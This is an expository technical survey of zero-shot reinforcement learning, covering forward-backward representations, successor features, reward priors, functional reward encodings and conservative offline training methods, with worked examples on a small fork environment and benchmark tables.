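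Each training step begins by sampling a batch of recorded transitions from state s to state s′ under action a. The algorithm also samples a separate batch of states x from the data and a batch of task vectors z.

Touati and Ollivier draw z from a rescaled Gaussian distribution. Training therefore needs no list of tasks, but the choice of distribution acts as an implicit prior over rewards. The direction of z matters more than its length because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, follow a later practice and draw about half of the vectors from a sphere. They compute the rest from B at recorded states, because B(x) encodes the task of reaching x.

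F and B then have to fit the Bellman equation for M. Dividing that equation by ρ(x) gives the target

F(s, a, z)·B(x) = 1[s = x]/ρ(x) + γ F(s′, a′, z)·B(x),

where 1[s = x] is 1 if s and x are the same state and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′. Direct regression on this target is impractical because ρ is unknown and, in a continuous space, two randomly drawn states almost never coincide. Expanding the squared error solves both problems. The troublesome term now appears only multiplied by F·B(x), and the average of that product over x is simply F(s, a, z)·B(s), because the ρ in the average cancels the ρ in the denominator. What remains is the temporal-difference loss:

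E[(F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(x))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z)·B(s)].

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, as in the training of successor features. The first term makes the estimates for successive states consistent, and the second raises the estimate for the agent's current state. Touati and colleagues note that F = B = 0 is not a solution, so this loss avoids the collapse that affects some feature-learning methods.

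When z encodes a reward at B, the policy goes from H to B, and the correct ratio for B from H is 9/0.135 ≈ 66.7. If the algorithm draws the recorded step from S to H and x = B, it moves the step's ratio for B towards 0.9 × 66.7 = 60, the entry in the table. If it draws x = A with the same step, it moves the ratio for A towards 0.

The loss does not determine the scale of F and B, since doubling F and halving B gives the same product. The algorithm therefore adds an orthonormality penalty, of the same kind that RLDP uses, to push E[BBᵀ] towards the identity matrix.

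When there are only a few discrete actions, the policy needs no separate training, because the program can compute F(s, a, z)·z for each action and pick the one with the largest value. During training, Touati and Ollivier sampled actions instead, giving the best action the highest probability. Continuous actions require a separate policy network, as with successor features. Touati and colleagues also added a second loss for F(s, a, z)·z, since the policy uses only this value.

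### From a reward to a task vector

After training, the agent averages r(x)B(x) over states labelled with rewards to get z. For a known target g, it can use z = B(g). Touati and Ollivier had the agent avoid forbidden places by subtracting a multiple of B(x) from z for each forbidden place x, which worked in the mazes, with the robot arm and in Ms. Pacman.

The labelled states must have the same distribution ρ as the training data. Suppose the fork has a reward of 1 at both A and B, so going to A is better, with a return of 9 against 8.1 for B. With the exact representation, an agent that averages over an equal number of labels from each of the six states acts as if the reward were 0.37 at A and 1.23 at B, because A is common in the training data and B is rare. It therefore goes to B. Touati and Ollivier correct for the mismatch using the averages of BBᵀ under the two distributions, so the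 agent does not have to keep its training data.

A large dimension also makes overfitting more likely at this stage. With a perfect representation and only N labelled states, the agent finds the optimal policy for a reward that is zero everywhere except at those N states. In Touati and Ollivier's bound, the error from a limited number of labels grows with √(d/N). Using fewer dimensions smooths the reward, which reduces overfitting but also blurs real detail.

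### How much an imperfect representation can cost

Touati and Ollivier bound the damage from errors in F and B. Let ε be the largest error in F·B over all starting states and actions, where the error for one start is the average absolute difference from M/ρ over the data. Then the chosen policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

3ε‖r‖/(1 − γ),

where ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward. Averaging over ρ cancels the division by ρ, so ε is just the total discounted time that the model assigns to the wrong states.

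Each unit of time assigned to the wrong state changes the estimated value by at most ‖r‖, so the estimate F·z_r differs from the chosen policy's true Q-function by at most δ = ε‖r‖. The estimate is also the exact optimal Q-function for a reward that differs from r by at most 2δ. Changing the reward by that much changes optimal values by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Adding the original δ gives the bound, which is that the policy's values are within 3δ/(1 − γ) of optimal.

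The guarantee is informative mainly when ε is close to zero. Suppose the four-dimensional backward representation B in the fork example ignores states S and H. On the way from state S to state B, the model then leaves out one unit of time at S and 0.9 at H, so ε = 1.9. For the reward with the penalty at H, the bound is 3 × 1.9 × 1.2/0.1 ≈ 68, but the agent loses only 0.18, and no policy could lose more than 9.9. Touati and Ollivier also prove a sharper inequality in which only errors one step away from the optimal path matter, but that path is unknown during training because the task is not yet known.

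In continuous spaces, a version of the bound holds for rewards that change gradually from state to state. Rewards that change sharply are harder, because a compressed model cannot put all its predicted time at one exact point.

### Can one representation cover all rewards?

Zheng and colleagues examined the claim in the title of Touati and Ollivier's paper, starting with the representation's dimension, d. Touati and Ollivier had shown that an exact representation exists if d is at least the number of state-action pairs, and Zheng and colleagues proved that no smaller d is enough. For any policy, the successor measure M over state-action pairs is an invertible matrix, so its rank equals the number of pairs. The product of F and B has rank at most d, so it can't equal M if d is smaller than the number of pairs.

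If the absorbing states in the fork have one action each, there are nine state-action pairs, and an exact representation for rewards that depend on actions needs nine dimensions. For rewards that depend only on the state, six are enough. An exact representation for a robot with continuous positions and joint angles would need infinitely many dimensions, so every agent in the benchmarks uses an approximation.

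They also show that any smaller dimension leaves some reward with an arbitrarily large error. When d is too small, some non-zero reward has the task vector z = 0, so the model predicts a value of 0 for every action, whatever the true values are. In the fork, if B maps H to the zero vector, a reward of 1 at H produces z = 0, although the agent could collect 0.9 by going there. If the reward at H is 1,000, the agent misses 900.

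The word "arbitrarily" refers to this scaling. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, the error for such an invisible reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. More importantly, making the reward larger never makes it visible. Touati and Ollivier had already acknowledged that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0. The theorem shows that such rewards always exist below the full dimension, but it does not establish how often people would want to use them.

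Training may also not reach a solution. When an algorithm evaluates a fixed policy, each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the difference between any two estimates by at least the factor γ. Repeating such an update, called a contraction, leads to the same answer from any starting point. FB changes its policies as it changes F, and Zheng and colleagues prove that its update is not a contraction. Their proof rotates all the vectors of F and B in the same way. This leaves the product F·B unchanged, so the original and rotated pairs give identical estimates of M. But the rotation changes F·z, which can change the policies and therefore make the next estimates differ. A contraction would keep identical estimates identical.

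This does not prove that FB fails to converge. It removes the standard argument for convergence, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question open.

### A test with three states

Zheng and colleagues tested FB in an environment with three states and three actions. From the starting state, one action stays there and each of the other two leads to a different absorbing state. The representations had nine dimensions, enough for an exact solution, and the researchers calculated the true successor measures during training instead of estimating them from samples. A failure therefore couldn't be due to too few dimensions or noisy data.

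After 100,000 training steps, FB's squared error in the successor ratio M/ρ had levelled off near 0.04. A small gap between the agent's policies and the optimal ones also persisted. Adding a constant to a reward and rescaling it did not change the predicted values as it should.

These errors are modest. If 0.04 is the average squared error per entry, a typical entry is off by 0.2, in a table whose rows each add up to 9. The experiment therefore shows that FB did not reach an exact solution in an easy environment, but it does not show that FB's policies were bad.

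To test other explanations, Zheng and colleagues varied the learning rate, the softness of the policy and the form of the networks, switched to the usual temporal-difference loss, and repeated the test in a ring of five states with random transitions. FB fell short each time. Some of the remaining error may come from the networks rather than the circular training. Touati and Ollivier had noted that F jumps wherever a small change in the reward changes the best policy, and a smooth network can only approximate a jump.

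### One-step FB

One-step FB, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, removes the circularity by learning the successor measure of a single policy, the one that produced the data. F no longer takes z as an input, and the loss uses the next action from the recorded data instead of one from π_z, so the target stays fixed during training. In the three-state test, where a random policy replaced recorded behaviour, all four error measures fell to 10⁻⁷ or below within 40,000 steps.

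The two sets of errors are measured against different targets. FB is meant to represent the optimal policies for all task vectors, while one-step FB represents a single random policy. A random policy is easier to model accurately, but doing so does not make the agent's behaviour optimal.

Given a reward, a one-step agent computes z in the usual way and takes the action with the highest F(s, a)·z. This is the best action if the agent then returns to its old behaviour. Researchers call this one step of policy improvement. Repeating it, and re-evaluating the policy each time, would eventually lead to an optimal policy, but one-step FB stops after the first round.

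In the fork, one step of improvement can undervalue H because the benefit of going there depends on choosing well afterwards. Suppose the data come from random actions, and the reward is 0.4 at A and 1 at B. Going to A is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. Going to H is worth only 8.1/3 = 2.7 under the old behaviour, because a random agent at H chooses B a third of the time. The one-step agent therefore goes to A, even though it would have chosen B at H and earned 8.1. A second round of improvement would have found this better route.

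### Benchmarks in 2022 and 2026

FB did best in the first broad comparison, by Touati and colleagues in 2022, which covered 13 tasks in a maze and with simulated robots. It averaged 81% of the score of an ordinary agent trained with rewards, while Laplacian features, the best of the ten alternatives, reached 74%. FB's highest average, 85%, came on one of the three exploration datasets. The researchers concluded that FB was consistently the best method.

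One of the ten alternatives resembled one-step FB. It factorised the successor measure of the policy that collected the data, but used only one of the two factors, as the feature map φ for ordinary successor features. The agent then learned a separate ψ for a family of policies. This variant did well on the walker and cheetah tasks, though not consistently.

Zheng and colleagues ran a wider comparison in 2026, with ten domains and 46 tasks. They reimplemented all the methods and tuned each one separately for each domain, because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. The first four rows of the table give average returns, with a maximum of 250 for jaco (a robot arm) and 1,000 for the other three. The remaining rows give success rates in per cent. ICVF, which scores highest in several rows, learns features by predicting which states an agent will visit on its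 way to various goals.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 (ICVF) |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 (ICVF) |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 (ICVF) |
| Jaco | 10 | 22 | 23 (ICVF) |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 34 (HILP) |
| Ant maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 29 (ICVF) |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 (HILP) |
| Scene with drawer and window | 6 | 8 | 19 (HILP) |
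| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 (TD-JEPA) |
| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 (TD-JEPA) |

One-step FB did better than FB in eight domains, and FB did better on walker and in the maze with teleports. Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 24% in their summary and 1.4 times in their results. The ratios for the ten domains do average about 1.4, but only about 1.2 without quadruped and jaco. Among the other eight domains, only the gain on cheetah is clearly larger than the variation between training runs.

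Both versions of FB did poorly on the manipulation tasks with measured states, where HILP did far better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward marks a single goal, so z reduces to a single backward vector, while HILP and ICVF learn about reaching goals directly. However, the comparison does not isolate the quality of the representations, because both FB versions gave extra weight to high-reward samples when computing z, while the other methods used ordinary least squares. Tu and colleagues' results on the same family of tasks show that the way z is computed can matter a lot.

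The 2026 results therefore overturn the broad conclusion of 2022 but do not establish a new best method. FB had the top score in none of the ten domains, though it still beat Laplacian features in six of the eight where Zheng and colleagues tested both. On quadruped, one-step FB scored more than twice as high as FB, even though only FB has a theorem guaranteeing optimal policies. That theorem requires an exact representation, which an agent with 50 dimensions and a continuous state space does not have. Adding dimensions is not a reliable remedy either, since the scores of one-step FB changed considerably but did not rise consistently when Zheng and colleagues varied its dimension between 25 and 512.

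## Which rewards "all rewards" means: the prior used in training

An approximate representation cannot serve all rewards equally well, so training requires an assumption about which rewards people will later specify. For successor features and forward-backward representations, the distribution of z acts as this assumption, or reward prior. Di Ventura and colleagues call training on such artificial rewards "pseudo reward-free".

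### The zero-shot loss

Researchers usually test a zero-shot agent on several tasks and report its average return. Ollivier proposes training for this average directly. Let β be the reward prior, and let Φ be the rule that turns a reward r into a task vector z = Φ(r). The zero-shot loss is

ℓ(Φ, π) = −E over r from β, and over starting states s₀, of V(s₀; r, π_Φ(r)),

where V(s₀; r, π) is the expected return of policy π from s₀ under reward r. The minus sign is there because training algorithms minimise. If β matched the tasks in the test, the agent with the lowest loss would also have the best test score.

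Because z is short, many rewards have to share a policy. In the fork, a reward consists of six numbers, and least squares with the features warmth and light reduces them to two. Changing the reward at S, H or D doesn't affect z, because those states are neither warm nor lit. Raising the reward at C by 1 while lowering it by 1 at B and by 0.3 at A also leaves z unchanged. Each z therefore corresponds to a four-dimensional family of rewards, and the agent follows the same policy for all of them.

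### The best policy for a group of rewards

Ollivier proves that the best policy for z is the optimal policy for the mean of the rewards that share z. The proof uses the linearity of value. Since M does not depend on the reward, the average value of a policy π from s₀ over the rewards that share z is

E[Σₓ M(s₀, x) r(x) | z] = Σₓ M(s₀, x) E[r(x) | z] = Σₓ M(s₀, x) r_z(x),

where r_z(x) is the mean reward at x, weighted by the prior. The right-hand side is the value of π under the single reward r_z, so the policy that is optimal for r_z has the highest average return over the whole group.

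Uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't make the agent more random or more cautious. Suppose two equally likely rewards in the fork share a task vector. Both give 0.4 at A, but one gives 3 at B and the other gives −2. The mean reward at B is 0.5, so going to B is worth 8.1 × 0.5 = 4.05 on average, while going to A is worth 3.6. The loss depends only on the average return, so the best policy always goes to B, even though it earns −16.2 half the time and a person might prefer the certain 3.6.

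### Four priors

Ollivier wants priors that assume as little as possible about the tasks, and defines four that make sense in any environment and need only the recorded data.

The white-noise prior draws the reward at each state independently, so knowing the reward at one state doesn't help predict the reward at its neighbour. Each reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(x), so states that are rare in the data tend to have larger rewards, positive or negative. In the fork's random data, the standard deviation is 1.5 at A and 2.7 at B. The probability of a reward function is proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/2), where ‖r‖² is the average of r(x)² over the data.

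The Dirichlet prior makes rewards smooth. It replaces ‖r‖² with

E[(r(s) − r(s′))²] + α‖r‖²,

where the average runs over recorded transitions from s to s′ and α is a small positive number. The first term makes a reward function less likely if it changes sharply along a transition. For example, a reward of 2 in one cell of a corridor and −2 in the next contributes a squared difference of 16, while 2 followed by 1.5 contributes only 0.25. The α term is needed because a constant reward has no differences at all.

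The single-goal prior draws a state x from the data and puts a reward of 1/ρ(x) there and 0 everywhere else. In the fork, it draws A 45% of the time, with a reward of 2.2, and B 13.5% of the time, with a reward of 7.4. Scaling by 1/ρ(x) keeps the average reward over the data at 1. Without it, values would vanish in a continuous space. Ollivier remarks that if all tasks were of this kind, an ordinary goal-reaching agent would be enough, so this prior is mainly useful in combination with others.

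A reward from the scattered-goals prior has several randomly drawn goal states, each with a random positive or negative weight. With two goals, for example, A might have weight 0.5 and B weight −1.2. Dividing each weight by ρ at that goal and by √2 gives a reward of about 0.8 at A and −6.3 at B. Using one goal with weight 1 gives the single-goal prior. If the weights are normally distributed and divided by the square root of the number of goals, the prior approaches white noise as that number grows.

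### The prior behind successor features

Ollivier proves that, under a white-noise prior, successor-feature agents make the best use of a given set of features by running the optimal policy for the least-squares fit φ·z. Any reward with task vector z equals φ·z plus a remainder e that is uncorrelated with the features over the data. The reward's squared size is therefore ‖φ·z‖² + ‖e‖², the same as that of φ·z − e. The density of the white-noise prior depends only on squared size, so the two rewards are equally likely. The remainders therefore cancel on average, and the mean reward given z is r_z = φ·z.

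This explains why the agent in the fork went to C when the only rewards were at A and B. Among all the white-noise rewards with the same z, the average reward at C is 0.96, so going to C is the best choice on average. It is a bad choice only if people rarely combine rewards at A and B with no reward at C, in which case the prior is wrong for their tasks.

A different prior can change the best policy even when the features and z stay the same. Goals at S, H and D all have z = (0, 0). Under white noise, the mean reward for this z is 0 everywhere, so every policy is equally good. Under the single-goal prior, the mean reward is 3.6 at each of S, H and D and 0 elsewhere, so the best policy goes through H to D. (This is a deduction from the two definitions, not a published result.)

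Benchmark rewards do not resemble white noise. Tu and colleagues report that replacing plain least squares with BLS, their ranking-based method, improved performance on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks and 18 of 20 other control tasks. All 65 tasks had dense rewards, meaning that most states carry some reward, so the mismatch is not confined to rare goals. However, imperfectly trained policies could account for part of the improvement, since Ollivier's result assumes that each π_z is optimal for φ·z.

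Forward-backward (FB) representations use the same kind of task vector, so the result also applies to their choice of policy. But FB learns its features without an explicit distribution over tasks, and Ollivier concludes that there is no reason to expect FB to be optimal if the prior is known. In that case, it is better to choose the features for that prior.

### Training on the loss directly

White noise in a continuous space has infinitely many independent values, so a program cannot draw a sample from it. Ollivier's main theorem shows that it does not have to. For white noise, the loss becomes

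ℓ = −1/(1 − γ) · E over z from N(0, C⁻¹), and over s from the occupancy of π_z, of φ(s)·z,

where C = E[φφᵀ] over the data. N(0, C⁻¹) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance C⁻¹, which is exactly how z is distributed when the rewards are white noise. The algorithm therefore only has to draw d numbers. The same formula holds for the Dirichlet prior if its smoothness-based product replaces the average over the data in both C and the calculation of z. The reward labels then have to cover pairs of successive states, which are not always available.

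Training alternates between improving the policies and updating the features φ. The algorithm draws task vectors z, improves each π_z for the reward φ·z, and estimates which states each policy visits most. It then changes φ to increase φ·z in those states. Multiplying φ by 10 would not increase φ·z, because C⁻¹ would make z ten times smaller. VISR, an earlier method derived from an information measure, minimises almost the same loss.

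Rewards with a few goals need a different formula because their mean given z is harder to write down. For these rewards, Ollivier's algorithm explicitly samples the goals and their weights, computes z from φ at the goals, and changes the features to increase the weighted time that π_z spends at the goals.

### Narrow features

Optimising the features for white noise produces an unwelcome dynamic that Ollivier calls "rich-get-richer", in which policies go where φ·z is high and training then raises φ·z there. One fully analysed case is an agent with a single feature that can reach any state and stay there. Its discount factor is near 1, so travel time hardly matters. The best feature is then positive at one state, negative at another and zero everywhere else.

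The formula shows why. (This short derivation is a deduction. Ollivier argues from the direction in which training changes φ.) Take 100 equally common states. With one feature, the agent goes to the state with the highest φ when z is positive and to the state with the lowest φ when z is negative. Its average return is proportional to

(highest φ − lowest φ)/√C,

where C is the average of φ² over the states. A non-zero value at any other state increases C without widening the gap, so the best feature is 1 at one state, −1 at another and 0 at the remaining 98. The sign of z then shows which of the two states has the higher reward. The agent compares two rewards, goes to the better state and ignores everything else.

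If the rewards are independent and normally distributed, the larger of two rewards is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 100 is on average 2.51 above it. (These are standard values for normal variables, not figures from Ollivier.) The agent thus gets less than a quarter of the possible gain over the mean, yet no other single feature does better under this prior.

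More features help, because by the same reasoning d features are enough to compare d + 1 states. An agent with 50 features would therefore earn at least 2.26 of the possible 2.51, but it would still ignore 49 of the 100 states. A person who put a reward at one of those 49 would get no useful behaviour. The problem is more serious for a robot, whose states far outnumber its features.

Even under the smoother Dirichlet prior, the best single feature is non-zero at only two states. These states are probably far apart, because neighbouring states have similar rewards and checking both would reveal little. Ollivier thinks that if these features seem undesirable, the prior does not match the tasks people care about.

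One remedy for narrow features is to train on a mixture of priors that includes the single-goal prior. Under that prior, the goal may be at any state, so a feature that is zero at most states cannot identify it, but one feature can be enough if it has a different value at every state. The loss for a mixture is the weighted average of the losses for each prior, so a program can choose a prior at random for each training step while using one set of features and policies. Ollivier expects this to help but says it is unclear how much.

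The other remedy is to penalise variance across rewards, by adding λ times the variance of the return to the loss. For a fixed policy with occupancy d(x), white noise gives this variance as

Σₓ d(x)²/ρ(x) · 1/(1 − γ)².

With 100 equally common states, staying in one state gives 100 times the variance of spreading time evenly over all 100. The penalty therefore discourages spending most of the time in a few states. When states are equally common, it is proportional to the sum of squared occupancies, which Pratticò and colleagues use to score coverage. Knowing z removes some of the uncertainty, but Ollivier suggests penalising the full sum because this simplifies the algorithm.

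The penalty also makes the agent more cautious. In the fork example where the reward at B is either 3 or −2, going to B gives a return of 24.3 or −16.2, a variance of about 410. If these are the only two rewards, the best policy with λ = 0.01 goes to A in most runs and to B in about one run in 18. With the penalty, a random policy can thus be better than any deterministic one, which never happens under the original loss. Ollivier derives the penalty but does not test it, and warns that it may not affect the features in an algorithm that computes occupancy from the policy alone. This is easier in FB, because the backward representation serves both as the features and as part of the occupancy estimate.

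Narrow features also depend on the agent's freedom to go straight to the best state. In a companion paper, Ollivier studies agents that receive a heavy penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. For these agents, normally distributed rewards, single goals and scattered goals all lead to the same optimal features. These are the reward functions for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. In a deterministic environment with a discount factor near 1, the features capture broad, long-range variation in the reward. The choice of prior therefore matters less when the policy can change only slightly. However, the result is an approximation for very strong penalties, and the paper gives no algorithm for finding the features.

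### Random functions as training rewards

A more direct approach is to write a program that generates many kinds of rewards and train on its output. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this with a prior that is an equal mix of three kinds of reward functions. The first gives −1 per step until the agent reaches a random goal. The second is a random linear function of the state, with most of its weights set to zero. The third is a small neural network with random weights.

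Their method, FRE, also replaces least squares, using an encoder network that takes 32 states with their rewards and outputs z. A decoder network predicts the rewards of other states from z. Training penalizes the information in z so that the encoder keeps only what helps the prediction. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a policy on rewards from the same prior. Because the encoder is nonlinear, the agent is not restricted to rewards in the span of a set of features.

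FRE averaged 57 out of 100 over three groups of simulated tasks, compared with 24 for forward-backward (FB) representations and 18 for successor features. It used 32 labelled states per task, while the other two used 5,120. Its largest lead was on kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave or flipping a switch, where it scored 66, compared with 3 for FB and 1 for successor features. FB was better at making robots move at a given speed, scoring 64 to FRE's 34 with a walking robot and 51 to FRE's 20 with a running cheetah. The methods also used different learning algorithms, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the prior.

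In a second experiment, Frans and colleagues trained FRE on different parts of the prior with the same training budget, and tested it with a four-legged robot in a maze.

| Test task | All three kinds | Goals only | Linear only | Networks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 48.8 | 66.0 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Move in a given direction | 55.2 | 6.6 | 55.5 | −6.6 |
| Follow a random reward landscape | 21.3 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
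| Follow a hand-designed path | 63.8 | 8.3 | 50.5 | 65.4 |
| Average | 47.3 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 25.3 |

Agents did well on tasks that resembled their training rewards and often failed on others. The agent trained only on goals was the best at reaching goals but could hardly follow a direction. The full mixture had the highest average, which supports Ollivier's suggestion to mix priors, although it scored 17 points lower on goals than the goal-only agent. The random networks contributed little, since the mixture of only goals and linear functions averaged 46.9.

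Frans and colleagues call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc" and leave open whether a best general one exists. They avoid completely random rewards because no short vector can summarise them, and FRE trains z to reconstruct the reward. Ollivier does use white noise, but the zero-shot loss only requires z to select a good policy, and the environment's dynamics determine which differences between rewards matter for that selection.

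### Tasks drawn from recorded behaviour

Most successor-feature and FB agents draw z uniformly from a sphere. If the features are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, C is the identity matrix, and the z in Ollivier's theorem has a uniformly random direction too. The usual practice therefore amounts to a white-noise prior, apart from the length of z, which does not change the best policy. (This link is a deduction from the theorem.)

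*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* argues that most of these directions make poor training tasks. For a given z, the variance of the return ψ·z across policies is zᵀΣz, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the successor features ψ across policies. The average of zzᵀ over the unit sphere in d dimensions is I/d, so the average variance is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ divided by d. If policies differ only in two features, each with variance 1, the typical standard deviation between policies is 0.2 with 50 dimensions and 0.045 with 1,000. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same return, and training noise can hide the difference, which the paper calls signal dilution. A longer z would restore the differences, so the argument holds only if the noise does not grow in proportion to the length of z.

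The proposed remedy takes task vectors from the data. The algorithm picks 10,000 stretches of recorded behaviour, each of random length, adds up the discounted features along each one, and scales the sum to unit norm. The result is the task vector z under which that stretch earns the most reward. The algorithm then fits a mixture of normal distributions to these vectors, for which about 20 components are enough. Policy training draws z from this mixture and is otherwise unchanged.

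This raised scores by 20% on average. On walking, running and jumping tasks, it gave better results in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equal results in the other two. The advantage grew with the number of dimensions. At 750 and 1,000 dimensions, the cheetah and walker agents trained with uniform sampling almost completely failed, while agents trained on behavioural tasks kept much of their performance.

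The choice of recorded stretches matters, as the scores for four ways of drawing z show.

| Source of task vectors | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 464 | 560 | 634 |
| Whole recordings | 482 | 488 | 421 |
| Stretches of recordings | 512 | 579 | 678 |
| Mixture fitted to stretches | 579 | 611 | 704 |

Whole recordings contain several behaviours and, for the quadruped, long periods after it failed and could not recover. Shorter stretches of the recordings isolate individual behaviours, and the fitted mixture adds tasks that lie between them.

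Adding uniform tasks back to the mixture generally lowered scores, especially for the cheetah and the walker. The test tasks all reward ordinary movements such as standing, walking and running, which suit a prior based on recorded movements. The experiment does not show how an agent trained with that prior would handle an unusual request, so mixing priors could still help there. The paper acknowledges that its method may under-represent behaviours that are possible but rare in the data.

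It may also leave out tasks that involve avoiding something. In the fork, recorded stretches that end in A, B and C give the task vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), while one that ends in D gives no direction at all. None has a negative weight, but B is the single best destination only if warmth has a negative weight, since C is lit too. An agent trained on these vectors alone would get no practice at preferring B to C. (This is a deduction from the method. Learned features usually take both positive and negative values, which should make the gap smaller in practice.)

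## Limited data: cautious training and imitation of recorded behaviour

A zero-shot agent learns where actions lead from recorded transitions, whatever rewards it trains on. Many of the datasets in the comparisons so far came from programs that explored a simulator widely. Real machines produce less varied records, because their controllers repeat the same few behaviours. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) lists small, homogeneous datasets among three main obstacles to using these agents in the real world. Researchers have responded by making training more cautious about actions missing from the data, and by making policies imitate recorded behaviour. Both methods add terms to the training objective that do not depend on the task the agent is later given.

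### Why agents overvalue unseen actions

The training target of a forward-backward (FB) agent includes the value of the next action π_z would take, the one with the highest F·z, even if that action is not in the data. The network's estimate for such an action is unreliable. An estimate that is too low does little harm because the policy won't choose the action, but if the estimate is too high, the policy chooses the action and the inflated value enters the targets for earlier states. An agent that could still act would try the action and correct the estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed dataset cannot.

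Take the fork with a reward of 1 at both A and B, where the best policy goes to A and earns 9. The recordings contain steps from H to B and to C, but none from H to D. From H, going to B is worth 9 and going to D is worth 0, but the network happens to value the step to D at 12. The target for the step from S to H becomes 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than the 9 at A. The agent goes to H and then to D, and earns nothing. (The calculations on the fork in this section are deductions, like the earlier ones.)

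*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) reports that, in a simulated maze, FB predicted higher values as the dataset became smaller and less varied, although the agents' actual returns were low.

Single-task agents also have this problem, but training for every reward makes it worse. Data for a single task often come from a controller performing that task, so they contain good actions for it. A zero-shot agent has to learn many other tasks from the same data, and for many of them the best action is one that was not useful for the controller's task.

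Training on many tasks also makes errors unlikely to be harmless. Suppose the error in F for an unseen action is a vector e that is roughly the same for every z. The error in value is then e·z, which is positive for half of all directions of z, so the agent overvalues the action for about half of its tasks, whatever e is. (This argument is a deduction.) Because all tasks share B, bad targets for some tasks also distort the representation that the others use.

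### Conservative forward-backward representations

Jeen and colleagues adapt a remedy from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for single tasks. They add a penalty to the FB loss:

α · E[log Σₐ exp(F(s, a, z)·z) − F(s, a_rec, z)·z],

where a_rec is the action recorded in state s and α sets the strength. The sum runs over sampled actions, most of them not in the data, and its logarithm is close to the highest value among them. Minimising the penalty therefore lowers the highest values and raises those of recorded actions. The average includes randomly drawn task vectors, so the penalty applies to every task. The result is value-conservative FB, or VC-FB.

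In the fork, suppose the data contain the steps from H to B and from H to C equally often, and the estimated values are 9 for B, 0 for C and 12 for D. The penalty then pushes the value of D down with a force of 0.95α, and pushes the values of B and C up with forces of 0.45α and 0.5α. The value of D soon drops below that of B, as it should. But the penalty raises C slightly more than B, even though C has no reward, and the ordinary FB loss has to counteract this.

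Measure-conservative FB (MC-FB) applies the same idea to F·B(x), the predicted time in a state x. If the data do not show where an action leads, the model assumes that it is unlikely to lead to any particular state. Jeen and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, the method could backfire, because underestimating the time spent in a penalised state makes an unseen action look safer than it is. (This is a deduction from the formula.)

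One demonstration used a maze dataset with all leftward actions removed. The remaining actions were enough to reach either of two goals, but after a million training steps the FB agent reached neither. VC-FB reached both.

The main test of MC-FB and VC-FB used 17 tasks with a walker, a quadruped, a robot arm and a maze, and only 100,000 transitions from each dataset. FB scored 99 on average, MC-FB 136 and VC-FB 148. The gain was largest with data from a program that seeks out unfamiliar states, where VC-FB scored 2.5 times as high as FB. Nearly all the methods did poorly on data from random actions. With the full datasets, the averages were 256 for FB, 271 for MC-FB and 267 for VC-FB. The difference shrinks because a larger dataset contains more of the actions that the policies choose.

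More surprisingly, VC-FB reached 120% of CQL's score on the small datasets and MC-FB 111%, although CQL trained separately on each task, using that task's rewards. All three FB methods scored below CQL on the narrower recordings of the D4RL benchmark, where FB reached only 10% of CQL's score and the conservative versions roughly 56% and 68%. Jeen and colleagues suspect that such narrow data require more careful tuning of α.

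The choice of tasks in the penalty also matters, because protecting an agent against unseen actions on familiar tasks does not protect it on others. When Jeen and colleagues applied the penalty only to the tasks of reaching recorded states, the average score on the small datasets fell from 148 to 108.

### BREEZE: learning values from recorded actions only

In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty only partly corrects the estimates. On two walker tasks, FB and MC-FB both produced negative values for the successor measure, although no policy can spend a negative amount of time in a state. Their method, BREEZE, changes how the agent learns values and chooses actions, as well as the networks it uses.

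BREEZE learns a function V(s, z) that estimates the highest F·z among the actions recorded in s. It fits V by regression, weighting errors by 0.99 when a recorded action is worth more than V and by 0.01 when it is worth less, so V settles near the highest recorded value. At H in the fork, where the recorded values are 9 and 0, V is 8.91. The false value of 12 for D does not affect V. BREEZE then uses V in the targets for F·z, instead of the value of the policy's own action.

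The policy also stays close to the data:

π(a | s, z) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp(η(F(s, a, z)·z − V(s, z))),

where μ(a | s) is how often the recorded behaviour takes action a in state s. An action with μ = 0 never occurs. Jeen's thesis places methods for fixed datasets on a scale from pure imitation to full reinforcement learning, and η moves the policy along this scale. With η = 0 the policy copies the data, and with a very large η it takes the best recorded action.

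Suppose 90% of the recorded steps from S go to A and 10% go to H. With a reward of 1 at A and 1.2 at B, H is the better step, with a value of 9.72 against 9 for A, but with η = 1 the policy still goes to A 81% of the time. BREEZE reduces this effect by drawing several actions from the policy and taking the one with the highest F·z. With ten draws, the agent would go to H 87% of the time.

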